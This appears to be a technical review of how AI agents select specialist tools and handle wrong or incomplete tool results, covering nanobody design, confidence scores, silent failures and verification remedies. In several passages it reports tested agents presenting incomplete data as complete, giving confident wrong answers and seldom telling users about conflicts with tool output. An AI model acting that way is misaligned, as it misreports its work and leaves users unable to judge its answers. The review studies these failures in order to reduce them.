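Humans did the laboratory work and told the agents to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, put the human share of the project's written content at about 1%. This understates the researchers' influence, since they also chose the problem and decided which tools to provide.

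The pipeline started from four known nanobodies and repeatedly mutated and scored them. In each round, it combined the three programs' results into a weighted score and kept the best candidates. In one of the successful designs, a later round changed a position that an earlier round had already mutated.

A weighted score lets a strong result from one program make up for a weak result from another. Suppose the three results each run from 0 to 1 and count equally. A design with 0.9 from ESM, 0.3 from AlphaFold-Multimer and 0.9 from Rosetta averages 0.70, and beats a design with 0.65 from all three. If AlphaFold-Multimer's result counts double, the first design drops to 0.60 and loses. The choice of weights matters because a nanobody has to both be stable and fit its target. The results also aren't fully independent, because Rosetta worked on the structures that AlphaFold-Multimer predicted,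 so a wrong structure could distort both results.

The Virtual Lab produced 92 nanobody designs. Bacteria made more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, which suggests that the mutations had not ruined the nanobodies' structure. Two designs gained the ability to bind to new variants and also bound to the original strain. One bound to both JN.1 and KP.3, and the other bound to JN.1, although its parent nanobody did not.

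Two successes out of 92 can still be useful if testing every design is cheap. But Kim and colleagues report no comparison with random mutations or with designs by human experts, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. Binding is only a first step, and researchers still have to find out whether these nanobodies neutralize the virus and are safe. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, called the agents' pipeline creative but "very reasonable" in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

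### What AlphaFold's confidence score covers

Some specialist tools return an estimate of their own accuracy with each result. AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted arrangement around that amino acid matches the real one. It applies to a single result, unlike a capability profile.

A controller can respond to a low confidence score by looking for better evidence. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a large library of scientific tools for agents, describes an agent studying BLM, a protein that helps repair DNA. The agent found that AlphaFold's predicted structure had an average pLDDT of 60.5. It then searched for structures measured in the laboratory and found a detailed one of the protein's core. It recommended using the measured structures for drug design and AlphaFold's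 mainly to identify the unreliable regions.

The average alone would not have been enough to identify those regions. A protein that scores 90 in one half and 31 in the other also averages 60.5, although half of its structure is probably good. A controller therefore needs the score for the part of the protein that matters to its task.

A high pLDDT also doesn't show that a protein will bind to another. *Multimer* versions of AlphaFold return separate scores for that, such as ipTM, which estimates how accurately the program has placed the two proteins relative to each other. The nanobody-designing agent in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) uses pLDDT to measure folding and ipTM to measure binding. In *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers Targeting the IL-23 Cytokine* (2026), one set of designed proteins had a median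 pLDDT of about 89, but the researchers found no reliable predicted binding surface in any of them.

The same study shows how much pLDDT can depend on the program's settings. The researchers predicted the structures of 50 designs in two ways. The average pLDDT was 30.1 when the program had only each protein's sequence, and 86.3 when it also had the intended structure as a starting guess. They concluded that the first method had badly underrated the designs. But the starting guess might also have inflated the second score, so a controller needs to know how the program was run before it can interpret either number.

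Scores for binding are informative but far from conclusive. Anthropic tested several predictors on 3,532 designed proteins, of which laboratory tests had confirmed 391 as binders. It measured average precision, which is calculated by going down a ranked list of designs, noting at each real binder what share of the designs so far are real binders, and averaging those shares. A list with all the real binders first scores 1. AlphaFold3 scored 0.55 and a combination of three predictors scored 0.66. The top of such a list is therefore a much better place to look for binders than a random sample, but it still contains many failures.

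These scores may work less well for the Virtual Lab's kind of problem. Absci (2026), a drug-discovery company, cites studies in which structure predictors did poorly on antibodies and their targets. One solution is to test the scores on known cases first. *In silico discovery of nanobody binders to a G-protein coupled receptor* used known structures to find which of AlphaFold-Multimer's outputs distinguished nanobodies that bind to this family of receptors from those that don't. The researchers then screened new candidates with those outputs and found several that bound strongly in the laboratory.

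### Do agents pick the right specialist?

A confidence score helps only after the controller has picked a tool. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested how agents pick tools on four scientific tasks. The agents had access to several published specialist models, each listed with its name and links to its paper and code. They had to pick a model and write the code to run it, or answer without one. The main experiments used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 2,160 runs per task.

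The table shows average scores. The tasks use different measures, but 1 is perfect on all of them.

| Task | Language model alone | Specialist | Agent, when it finished | Runs finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxies' redshift from images | −2.70 | 0.75 | −0.11 | 76 |
| Finding promoters (switches for genes) in DNA | −0.03 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 89 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 62 |
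| Answering astronomy questions | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 95 |

On the first three tasks, the specialist was far better than the language model, and the agents gained a lot by using it. On astronomy questions, the specialist was an older and smaller language model called AstroSage. The agents used it in 99.8% of runs and lost about 43 correct answers out of 152 as a result.

The prompts partly explain this, because in three quarters of the runs they named the specialist associated with the task. But the agents used AstroSage in nearly all of the other runs too. Giving agents a tool that scored their answers against the correct ones hardly helped. In a follow-up on medical questions, every run used a specialist that was weaker than the agent's own model.

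Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist is better, or may never test their own answers against the specialist's. The agent could have found the difference by testing both models on 20 questions with known answers. Its own model would have got about 19 right and AstroSage about 13.

On the three tasks where the specialist was better, the information in the prompt affected the score more than the size of the language model did. The most helpful prompts explained how to run the specialist on the task. For Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested separately, extra time mattered more.

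Agents seem to do better when the task only requires naming a well-known tool. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), the two best models named suitable protein-design software in all ten runs but were much weaker at planning what to do with it.

Choosing among similar specialists is harder. Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Specialist*, assembled 55 models for reading chest X-rays. Thirteen of them answered multiple-choice questions, and the best of these was right 63.2% of the time. A nearest-neighbour router scored 41.5%, worse than the 46.5% from choosing at random. The researchers' selector, ToolSelect, scored 72.0%.

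ToolSelect chooses between specialists using a few dozen past examples of each one's work, with more weight on examples that resemble the new question. It also takes into account each specialist's answer to the new question. Having these answers before choosing probably explains part of its advantage over ordinary routers, but it requires running every candidate for every question.

The oracle scored 96.5%, but much of its lead may be luck. If each question has four options, at least one of thirteen models guessing independently would be right 97.6% of the time.

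Which specialist model is best can depend on what the user needs. On one set of X-rays, the model with the highest accuracy, 84%, found only 14% of the diseases present. Its accuracy was high because most diseases are absent from most X-rays. A hospital screening patients would need a model that misses fewer diseases, even if it raises more false alarms.

### ToolUniverse and silent failures

The Virtual Lab used three main programs. ToolUniverse, a library led by Harvard researchers, had 2,777 tools in July 2026. Of these, 2,421 give access to databases and other datasets, and 89 are machine-learning models. Agents can search the library and call every tool in the same format.

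Gao and colleagues gave agents 60 questions that required looking up facts in biomedical databases. Access to ToolUniverse raised the share answered correctly from 56.7% to 78.3% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and from 81.1% to 92.8% for one using GPT-5.5.

But a tool can run without an error and still return too little information. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse for such cases. They define a *silent failure* by three conditions:

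1. The tool call appears to succeed.
2. The information that comes back is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
3. Nothing adequately warns the agent or user about this.

For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might present them as the full set.

The researchers randomly sampled 63 databases and other scientific resources from the library. A language model read the documentation for each, looked for possible failures and wrote queries to test for them. An agent ran the queries and a language model judged the results. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

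That is 46% of the cases, but the queries targeted suspected faults, so ordinary calls may fail at a different rate. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers picked the 15 resources, describing the choice as random in one passage and as based on documented signs of failure in another.

### Where information gets lost

Two layers of software usually sit between the agent and the scientific resource. The resource has an *API*, an interface through which other programs can request data. A *wrapper* turns the agent's tool call into an API request and the reply into a tool return. A fault can arise in the resource, the API, the wrapper or the agent's reading of the result.

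Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the 91 failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper. Most of the others came from the resource itself or from the agent's interpretation. These counts are approximate because some labels don't match the paper's own definitions. For example, the researchers blame the wrapper for a missing function in KEGG, a database of biological pathways, but also report that KEGG's API doesn't offer that function.

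ToolUniverse's wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, has a clear fault. The database's API returns estimates of how complete each genome is and how much foreign DNA has contaminated it, but the wrapper leaves them out. An agent could therefore base an analysis on a badly contaminated genome without any sign of a problem.

In another case, the agent was at fault. It treated a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, as a raw count. ChIP-Atlas scores each site as −10·log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰.

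Known limits can get lost because each layer passes on only part of what the previous one offers. A database's website may show warnings and explanations that its API leaves out. The wrapper's developer then decides which parts of the API's reply to keep. Dropping some parts is reasonable, since Singh and colleagues saw single replies that nearly filled the agent's available input. But the developer may drop a field that shows whether a record is reliable because it looks unimportant.

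ToolUniverse's standard format for tool descriptions covers a tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, but has no separate field for known limits. Human experts review every tool before it enters the library. If a tool connects to an authoritative database, they check that its wrapper returns the same records as the database. A wrapper could pass that check and still omit important details from each record.

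ToolUniverse also has a program that tests tools and rewrites their descriptions to match what they do. It can correct a false claim about a tool's output, but it may not detect that the wrapper leaves out information.

### Possible remedies

Singh and colleagues propose seven remedies, including automatic tests for lost information, regular retesting, machine-readable lists of each tool's limits, and warnings that stay attached to a result until the final answer. They also propose measuring "contextual reliability", meaning how well the whole process preserves the information and meaning that a conclusion needs. They don't give a formula for it, so developers can't yet use it to compare tools.

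Automatic tests are probably the easiest place to start. A program could compare the fields in an API's reply with those in the wrapper's output and flag every omission for a developer to justify. This would catch the BV-BRC fault, but not omissions by the API itself, which were more common in the audit. Finding those requires comparing the API's reply with the website or the original data.

Clearer labels can fix some faults. If ChIP-Atlas's wrapper labeled its score "−10·log₁₀(q)" instead of "score", an agent would be less likely to mistake it for a count. Similarly, a search tool could return "1,000 of 61,000 records" with its results. These notes use few tokens and appear only when they matter, while a full list of limits for every tool would take up a lot of the controller's input.

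A controller may still ignore a warning, as models often did when Xu and colleagues told them that a tool had changed. When a limit is serious, it may be safer for the software to block the agent's conclusion until the agent has retrieved the missing information.

Singh and colleagues haven't tested any of their remedies. They noticed that agents usually told the user about obvious errors, such as an unavailable API, but often failed to mention possible gaps in a result. Researchers can measure this more precisely by deliberately corrupting a tool's output, because they then know exactly what is wrong.

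## What agents do when a tool returns a wrong answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of three tools and recorded what 14 language models did with it. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several open models.

- **Web search**, for 418 factual questions. The edited results supported a wrong answer that had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
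- **A sub-agent**, another language model that summarized papers and novels. Each summary had one false main claim.
- **A code executor**, for 300 arithmetic problems. It made every number in the output up to twice as large or as little as half as large, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The *adoption rate* is the share of cases with wrong tool content in which that content ends up in the model's final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items that the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three tries. The table shows averages across the 14 models, in per cent.

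| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The first figure for the sub-agent is low because a summary counted as correct only if it matched one particular claim.

The models adopted cruder errors less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted 24.5% of the code executor's results that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101.

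How often a model accepts a tool's wrong answers can depend on the tool. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible wrong results from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search.

Larger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3% and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. With one run per question, the test is too small to rank the four.

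Errors did more damage when a task needed two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of these tasks when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both returned wrong results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents can do worse with persistently misleading results than with no results, even if they benefit from the tool's correct results.

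### When deferring is rational

Adopting a tool's wrong answer isn't always a mistake, because the controller doesn't know that the answer is wrong. Suppose the controller is right with probability a and the tool with probability t. Their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. They then disagree unless both are right, and when they disagree the tool is right with probability

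t(1 − a)/(1 − t·a)

If the controller and the tool make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer, the controller should side with the tool in a disagreement whenever the tool is more accurate overall. For example, if the controller is right 85% of the time and the tool 98%, the probability that the tool is right when they disagree is 0.147/0.167, or about 0.88, so the controller should defer. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, that probability is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The controller is then right with probability 0.53, and both are wrong in the remaining cases.

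By this rule, much of the models' adoption of wrong answers in the search test was reasonable. Six of the models answered about 53% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% with uncorrupted search results. If a model's memory and an uncorrupted search result disagreed, the search result would therefore be right about 88% of the time. In the test, however, every relevant result was wrong, which a model had no reason to expect.

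Under the rule, the models were also not at fault in a follow-up test, where a sub-agent read a long text and reported on it, and the controller answered a multiple-choice question without seeing the text. The adoption rate was 94.7%. Without the report, the models had scored only 40%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers.

But t should be the chance that this particular result is right, given what it looks like. Python almost never makes arithmetic errors, so a model has good reason to trust it before seeing the output. If the output has the wrong sign, the model should no longer trust it. The models adopted 56.3% of plausible wrong results when the sign was unchanged, and still adopted 14.7% when it was reversed.

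The override rates are also harder to justify. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the corrupted search results. If a model is 99% reliable on such a fact and search is 98% reliable, search is right in only a third of their disagreements.

Models overrode their own knowledge almost as often on facts that never change (53.9%) as on facts that change quickly (56.1%). If they took account of their own knowledge, they would override it less often on facts that never change, because their memory of these can't be out of date.

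#### Tools with natural errors

Experiments that deliberately corrupt tool outputs may exaggerate the problem, so tests with naturally occurring tool errors are a useful comparison. In *ToolGate* (2026), when a model had first interpreted an image correctly, it switched to a wrong answer after 13.9% of wrong tool outputs (43 of 309). The model could compare the output with the image, which probably helped. The figure is approximate because language models judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging often disagreed.

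Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a specialist neural network that predicts a paper's subject from its text and citations. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the network at least 97.6% of the time. They call this blind deference, but by the rule above it was mostly sensible. The network was more accurate than the model alone in all three groups of papers. In the group where the network did best, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the model alone.

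The model could have checked the tool's answer by also requesting a score that flags likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made only one call, for the predicted subject.

Better judgment would have been difficult, though, because a controller sometimes has no good way to tell which of a tool's answers are wrong. In the same group, a perfect choice among the answers from the network, the model itself and an agent with a different tool would have been right 93% of the time. But across all the papers, the best selection method using four available signals, including the network's confidence, achieved at most a third of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

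### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the answer

In the code executor test, some models worked out the right answer and then gave the tool's wrong one. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-30B-Think answered incorrectly, its reasoning mentioned a conflict or some other problem with the tool's result 87.9% of the time, and the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-235B-Think, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and these mentioned the correct value less than 1% of the time, so it is unclear how common the pattern is in other models.

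A model that mentions the correct value may not believe it. It may do a long multiplication by hand, get a different result from Python's and reasonably assume that the mistake was its own. The test also made the error hard to resolve, because the executor distorted every number by the same factor on every call, so running the code again seemed to confirm the wrong result.

The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. When six models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead of the tool, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two setups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call a tool, so this doesn't prove that models trust tools more than people. For search results, the adoption rate was similar whether they came from the tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%).

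An agent that defers to a tool should still tell the user about the disagreement. Only 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong content from search or the code executor included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of its wrong search answers. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%. Even when a tool is right in 88% of disagreements, an agent that always defers to it will be wrong in about one in eight of them, and a one-sentence warning would tell the user to check the answer.

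The models' internal activity also differs between right and wrong results. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on three models' activity just after the first tool return, using only cases where the model went on to accept the result. The probes separated correct from wrong results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in decisions about whether to call a tool. As in that case, the probes may be detecting something simpler than knowledge of an error, such as an unexpectedly large or small number.

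The researchers then pushed the models' activity in the direction associated with wrong results. A gentle push reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong results from 23% to 29%, without lowering its accuracy with correct results. A push four times as strong cut its accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%. For the other two models, a gentle push reduced adoption slightly but improved accuracy little or not at all.

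### Errors that come without a message

Many tool failures produce an error message, which should make them easier to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these with silent failures in 1,920 trials of six models on tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. In trials with a fault, the tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a correctly named input, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. A language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

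Agents reported a problem for 91.3% of the announced errors and 58.8% of the silent wrong values, but also in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. If false alarms are equally common when there is a fault, some of the correct reports were coincidences, and the corrected detection rates are about 88% for announced errors and 44% for silent ones.

Agents detected the three kinds of announced error at almost identical rates, although the errors require different responses. Agents therefore seem to react mainly to the error message itself. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as missing it, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

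A tool can also fail silently by leaving out data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four models through 2,100 trials with faulty tools. In one trial, an agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows. Agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of trials when tools returned incomplete data, and in 15.3% when the system denied access to the data. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, but the $32,000 figure was a correct sum of the rows the tool returned.

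How often agents answer wrongly seems to depend on the content of the tool's output. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave a wrong answer in 35.2% of trials when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents handle wrong results is mixed. Removing the written reasoning raised the share of confident wrong answers in Kaynar and colleagues' trials from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible wrong results from all three tools. But Kraishan found that reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without reasoning. Kraishan counted what agents said next,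 while the other two studies graded final answers, so the reasoning models may have had doubts that they didn't state. They changed their next action more often than the other models but recovered from the fault about as often.

### A second attempt is not an independent check

An agent that suspects an error can try again or look for other evidence. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) compares these options using ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which a program alters the tool's output but leaves the underlying data intact. For example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The agent could find the mistake by checking the original table. In three agent systems using an OpenAI model, such errors reduced the success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points.

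Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89% of the tasks in a single attempt despite the errors. Starting over and using the second answer raised this to 100%. A second run told to check the first answer against the data reached only 90%, or 97% when also given a checklist of common errors.

The plain second attempt did so well because the program corrupted only the first relevant output. Any later call returned correct data, whether or not the agent was trying to check. The 90% score for checking is also probably too low, because on a separate set of 20 tasks the automatic scorer gave the same method 80%, while human graders accepted every answer. The experiment therefore shows only that instructions to check add little when a retry already returns correct data, not that retrying is better than checking.

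A smaller experiment confirmed that recovering from a wrong answer depends largely on whether the second run receives correct data. When it did, plain retries succeeded in 48 of 48 cases and reviews of the first answer in 47 of 48. When the data was still corrupted, both methods failed every time. In a larger test with repeated corruption, the scorer found 101 cases where an agent checked its answer and still gave the wrong one. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data.

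An agent can check a tool's answer by running a new calculation on the same data or by consulting a different source. A new calculation can catch a mislabelled store, but not a mistake in the sales table. None of ToxicBench's tasks provides a second source, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well agents use one.

Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time because some of its records are out of date. Repeating the call returns the same record, so the chance of error is still 2%. Now suppose the agent also checks an independent source that is right only 90% of the time. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. If the two sources agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.02%. Checking a less accurate source can therefore be much more useful than calling the original tool again, as long as the two sources' mistakes are unrelated.

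Extra attempts also take time. In ToxicBench, a second attempt increased the average time per task from about 17 to 36 seconds.

### Instructions to verify

A remedy should make a model reject more wrong results without rejecting correct ones. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. In "Compare", they told the model to weigh the tool's result against its existing knowledge. In "Verify", they told it to make one different check, such as a search for opposing evidence, if the two conflicted. In "Disclose", they told it to explain any conflict to the user.

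The table shows the change in accuracy when the tool was right and in the adoption rate when it was wrong, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: accuracy | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

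Whether an instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 5% of search results are wrong, the "compare" instruction gains about 0.3 points on those results and loses 3.1 on the correct ones. This generously assumes that the agent answers correctly every time the instruction stops it from adopting a wrong result. The instruction breaks even only if about 38% of results are wrong, an error rate at which few people would keep using a search engine.

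The "Verify" instruction is the best of the three because it lowered adoption of wrong results for every tool with no clear loss of accuracy. But its effect varied between models, and between tools for the same model. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3% with the code executor but didn't fall with search. Even with this instruction, the six models adopted 70% of the wrong search results on average.

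Vaguer instructions may not help at all. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to briefly check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never make up a value. This reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. When the data was incomplete, though, the rate went from 38% to 40%, perhaps because agents can't report missing data unless they notice it's missing.

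### Reliability labels

A tool's developer could also attach a reliability rating to each result. Yang and colleagues added such labels to the wrong search results and told six models to consider them. The adoption rate was 75.4% without labels, 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low". The rate varied even less among labels naming the source as Reuters, Wikipedia, Reddit or X, from 71.1% to 72.4%.

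The models made little use of the numerical reliability labels. When the stated reliability was 0.10, they still adopted 71.5% of the wrong results. Suppose this label means that a search result has a 10% chance of being right, and the model is right 53% of the time from memory. Search is then right only about 5% of the time when the two disagree, so the model should always keep its own answer.

The researchers tested the labels only on wrong results, so a "Low" label might also make models reject correct ones. The labels had no statistically clear effect without the instruction to consider them.

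This is a problem for capability profiles because a controller could estimate a tool's reliability accurately and still give that estimate almost no weight when deciding whether to accept a result. Developers may do better to build the decision into the software, for example by requiring a second source whenever the estimated reliability is low.

### Further training

Training models to resist wrong results has so far produced small and inconsistent gains. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on search questions with several methods. The most consistent method used 327 pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair reacting to the same wrong result, and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered the rate at which Qwen3-30B adopted wrong results from 83.1% to 78.4%, but its accuracy when given correct results also fell, from 92.8% to 91.1%. For the other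 two models, the adoption rate fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers mostly preserved accuracy, but two of the three models adopted wrong tool results slightly more often. Training GPT-OSS-20B on a Qwen model's successful answers, including 64 where the Qwen model had resisted a wrong result, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. The examples may have been less suitable for GPT-OSS because they came from a different model. These training sets were small, so the results don't rule out larger gains from more data.

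*AgentRobustBench* (2026) suggests that training can help. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,881 examples with several kinds of disturbance in the tool environment raised its accuracy under one kind from 18.8% to 30.3%, while its accuracy without disturbances stayed at about 64%. The model still lost more than half of its normal accuracy under that disturbance.

### Checks by a program

Some checks don't depend on the controller's judgment. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes a program that pauses a model after it has written code and calculates the average probability the model gave to the code's tokens. If this average is above a threshold, the program prompts the model to accept the result of running the code. This can help when the likely error is in the model's own code, but it can't detect a fault in the tool because the program calculates the average without using the result.

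Kaynar and colleagues instead check the final answer against what the tools returned. Their program looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals. If something doesn't match, the agent can revise its answer once. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks for mistakes after a tool reports an error, and checks whether the final answer addresses the right question. These measures together raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Most of the gain in correct answers remained without the check that the answer addressed the right question.

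An earlier version relied on a language model to judge whether each answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so it was little better than chance at telling them apart. A mistaken rejection does less harm if the agent can revise its answer.

The full system helped least with incomplete data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the revenue example, the agent's total matches the rows it received, so recalculating it doesn't reveal the error. To catch it, the agent needs information from outside those rows, such as the full table's row count.

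## How people learn to use tools, and how far the analogy holds

Researchers who build controllers often justify their designs by pointing to what people do. Xiao and colleagues justify ToolMem's notes by claiming that people "snowball their understanding" of different tools by using them, then pick the best one for each new task. *ToolOrchestra* defends letting a small model direct larger ones by arguing that people routinely call on resources of "greater-than-human intelligence", including experts and software. The phrase is loose, since experts are human, but the idea is that people get help from experts and tools more capable than themselves.

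Both papers use these claims as motivation and don't test them. But psychologists and neuroscientists have studied related questions, and four lines of their research roughly match the four decisions in delegation: whether to use a tool, which one to use, how to use it, and whether to accept the result.

### Whether to use a tool

Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, studied when people rely on their memory and when they use an aid. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, describe the task from that study and use a shorter version of it. Participants drag numbered circles off the screen in order. A few circles briefly show a colour when they appear, and participants must later drag these to the side of the screen with that colour.

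A participant can remember these instructions and earn 10 points for each one carried out correctly. Or they can set a reminder, by moving the circle next to the right side as soon as it appears, and earn fewer points. The number of points on offer for reminders changes from trial to trial. The two options are equally good when reminders earn

10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

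points. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should therefore use reminders when they earn more than 6 points. This is a version of the rule V·p − c in which the cost of the tool is a smaller prize.

In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, 164 people played for a small bonus. Those who had only ordinary practice expected to remember 47% of the instructions but remembered 65%. On average, they switched to reminders when a reminder was worth about 5.1 points, although their break-even point averaged 6.7. If a reminder was worth 6 points, a typical participant in this group would have earned 5.8 points per instruction with reminders and 6.5 from memory, so choosing reminders would have lost them about a tenth of the possible score.

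The other group predicted their score before each of five practice trials and then learned their actual score and whether they had guessed too high or too low. This cut the gap between the break-even point and where they switched from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people found the same pattern and showed that predicting without feedback didn't help.

People seem to overuse tools partly because they misjudge their own ability. In one 2020 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues changed participants' confidence by making practice easier or harder and by wording feedback more or less kindly. The more confident participants set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better. Zeng and colleagues proposed that language models make needless tool calls for the same reason, but their evidence is weaker. A similar experiment on a model would change its estimate of its ability without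 changing the ability itself, then count its tool calls.

People can also have something like the knowing-doing gap. Ngai and Gilbert describe an earlier study in which nine trials of feedback made people's estimates of their memory more accurate but left their use of reminders unchanged. The 2026 experiments added the bonus and a more sensitive measure at the same time, so it is unclear which of them explains the different result.

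The analogy is less helpful for explaining why people and models overuse tools. People set unnecessary reminders partly to avoid mental effort, and they set fewer when they are paid for good choices. Language models seem to overuse tools because much of their training rewards correct answers regardless of how many tool calls they make. In both cases, unnecessary use falls when it lowers the reward.

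People also have a reason to limit their tool use that a deployed controller lacks. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes research suggesting that setting reminders may reduce the brain's opportunity to learn to remember unaided. A controller whose parameters stay fixed doesn't get worse at arithmetic by using a calculator.

### Which tool to use, and when to switch

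Someone picking up a drinks can has to choose how hard to lift before knowing its weight. If the can looks full but is empty, the hand shoots up, and the person corrects the movement almost at once. Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, proposed how the brain does this.

In their theory, the brain has many pairs of a *controller* and a *predictor*, each suited to one kind of situation. (Here a controller is a part of the brain that generates commands to the muscles.) Each predictor receives the current command and predicts what will happen next. Each pair then gets a share of control, called its responsibility:

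λᵢ = qᵢ·exp(−eᵢ²/s²) / [q₁·exp(−e₁²/s²) + … + qₙ·exp(−eₙ²/s²)]

Here eᵢ is the error of predictor i, and qᵢ is how suitable pair i seemed beforehand from cues such as the look of the can. The constant s determines how quickly a pair's share of control falls as its error grows. The shares add up to 1, and the final command is the average of the controllers' commands, weighted by these shares.

Suppose there are two pairs, one for full cans and one for empty ones. The can looks full, so q is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Given the brain's command, the "full" predictor predicts that the can will rise 2 cm, and the "empty" predictor predicts 6 cm. The can rises 6 cm. If s is 2 cm, the "full" pair's factor is exp(−16/4), or about 0.018, and the "empty" pair's is 1. The "full" pair's share of control falls from 0.90 to 0.14, so the "empty" pair now has most of the control.

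Wolpert and Kawato use prediction errors because a failed movement shows that the active controller was unsuitable but gives no information about the others. Every predictor receives the same command, so a single movement tests all of them.

This helps explain why agents have trouble when a tool stops working. A failed call usually gives evidence about only that tool, so the agent has to try the others, as GPT-5.5 did in Ye's experiment with scheduling tools. ToolSelect, which receives every chest X-ray model's answer before choosing one, comes closer to Wolpert and Kawato's scheme.

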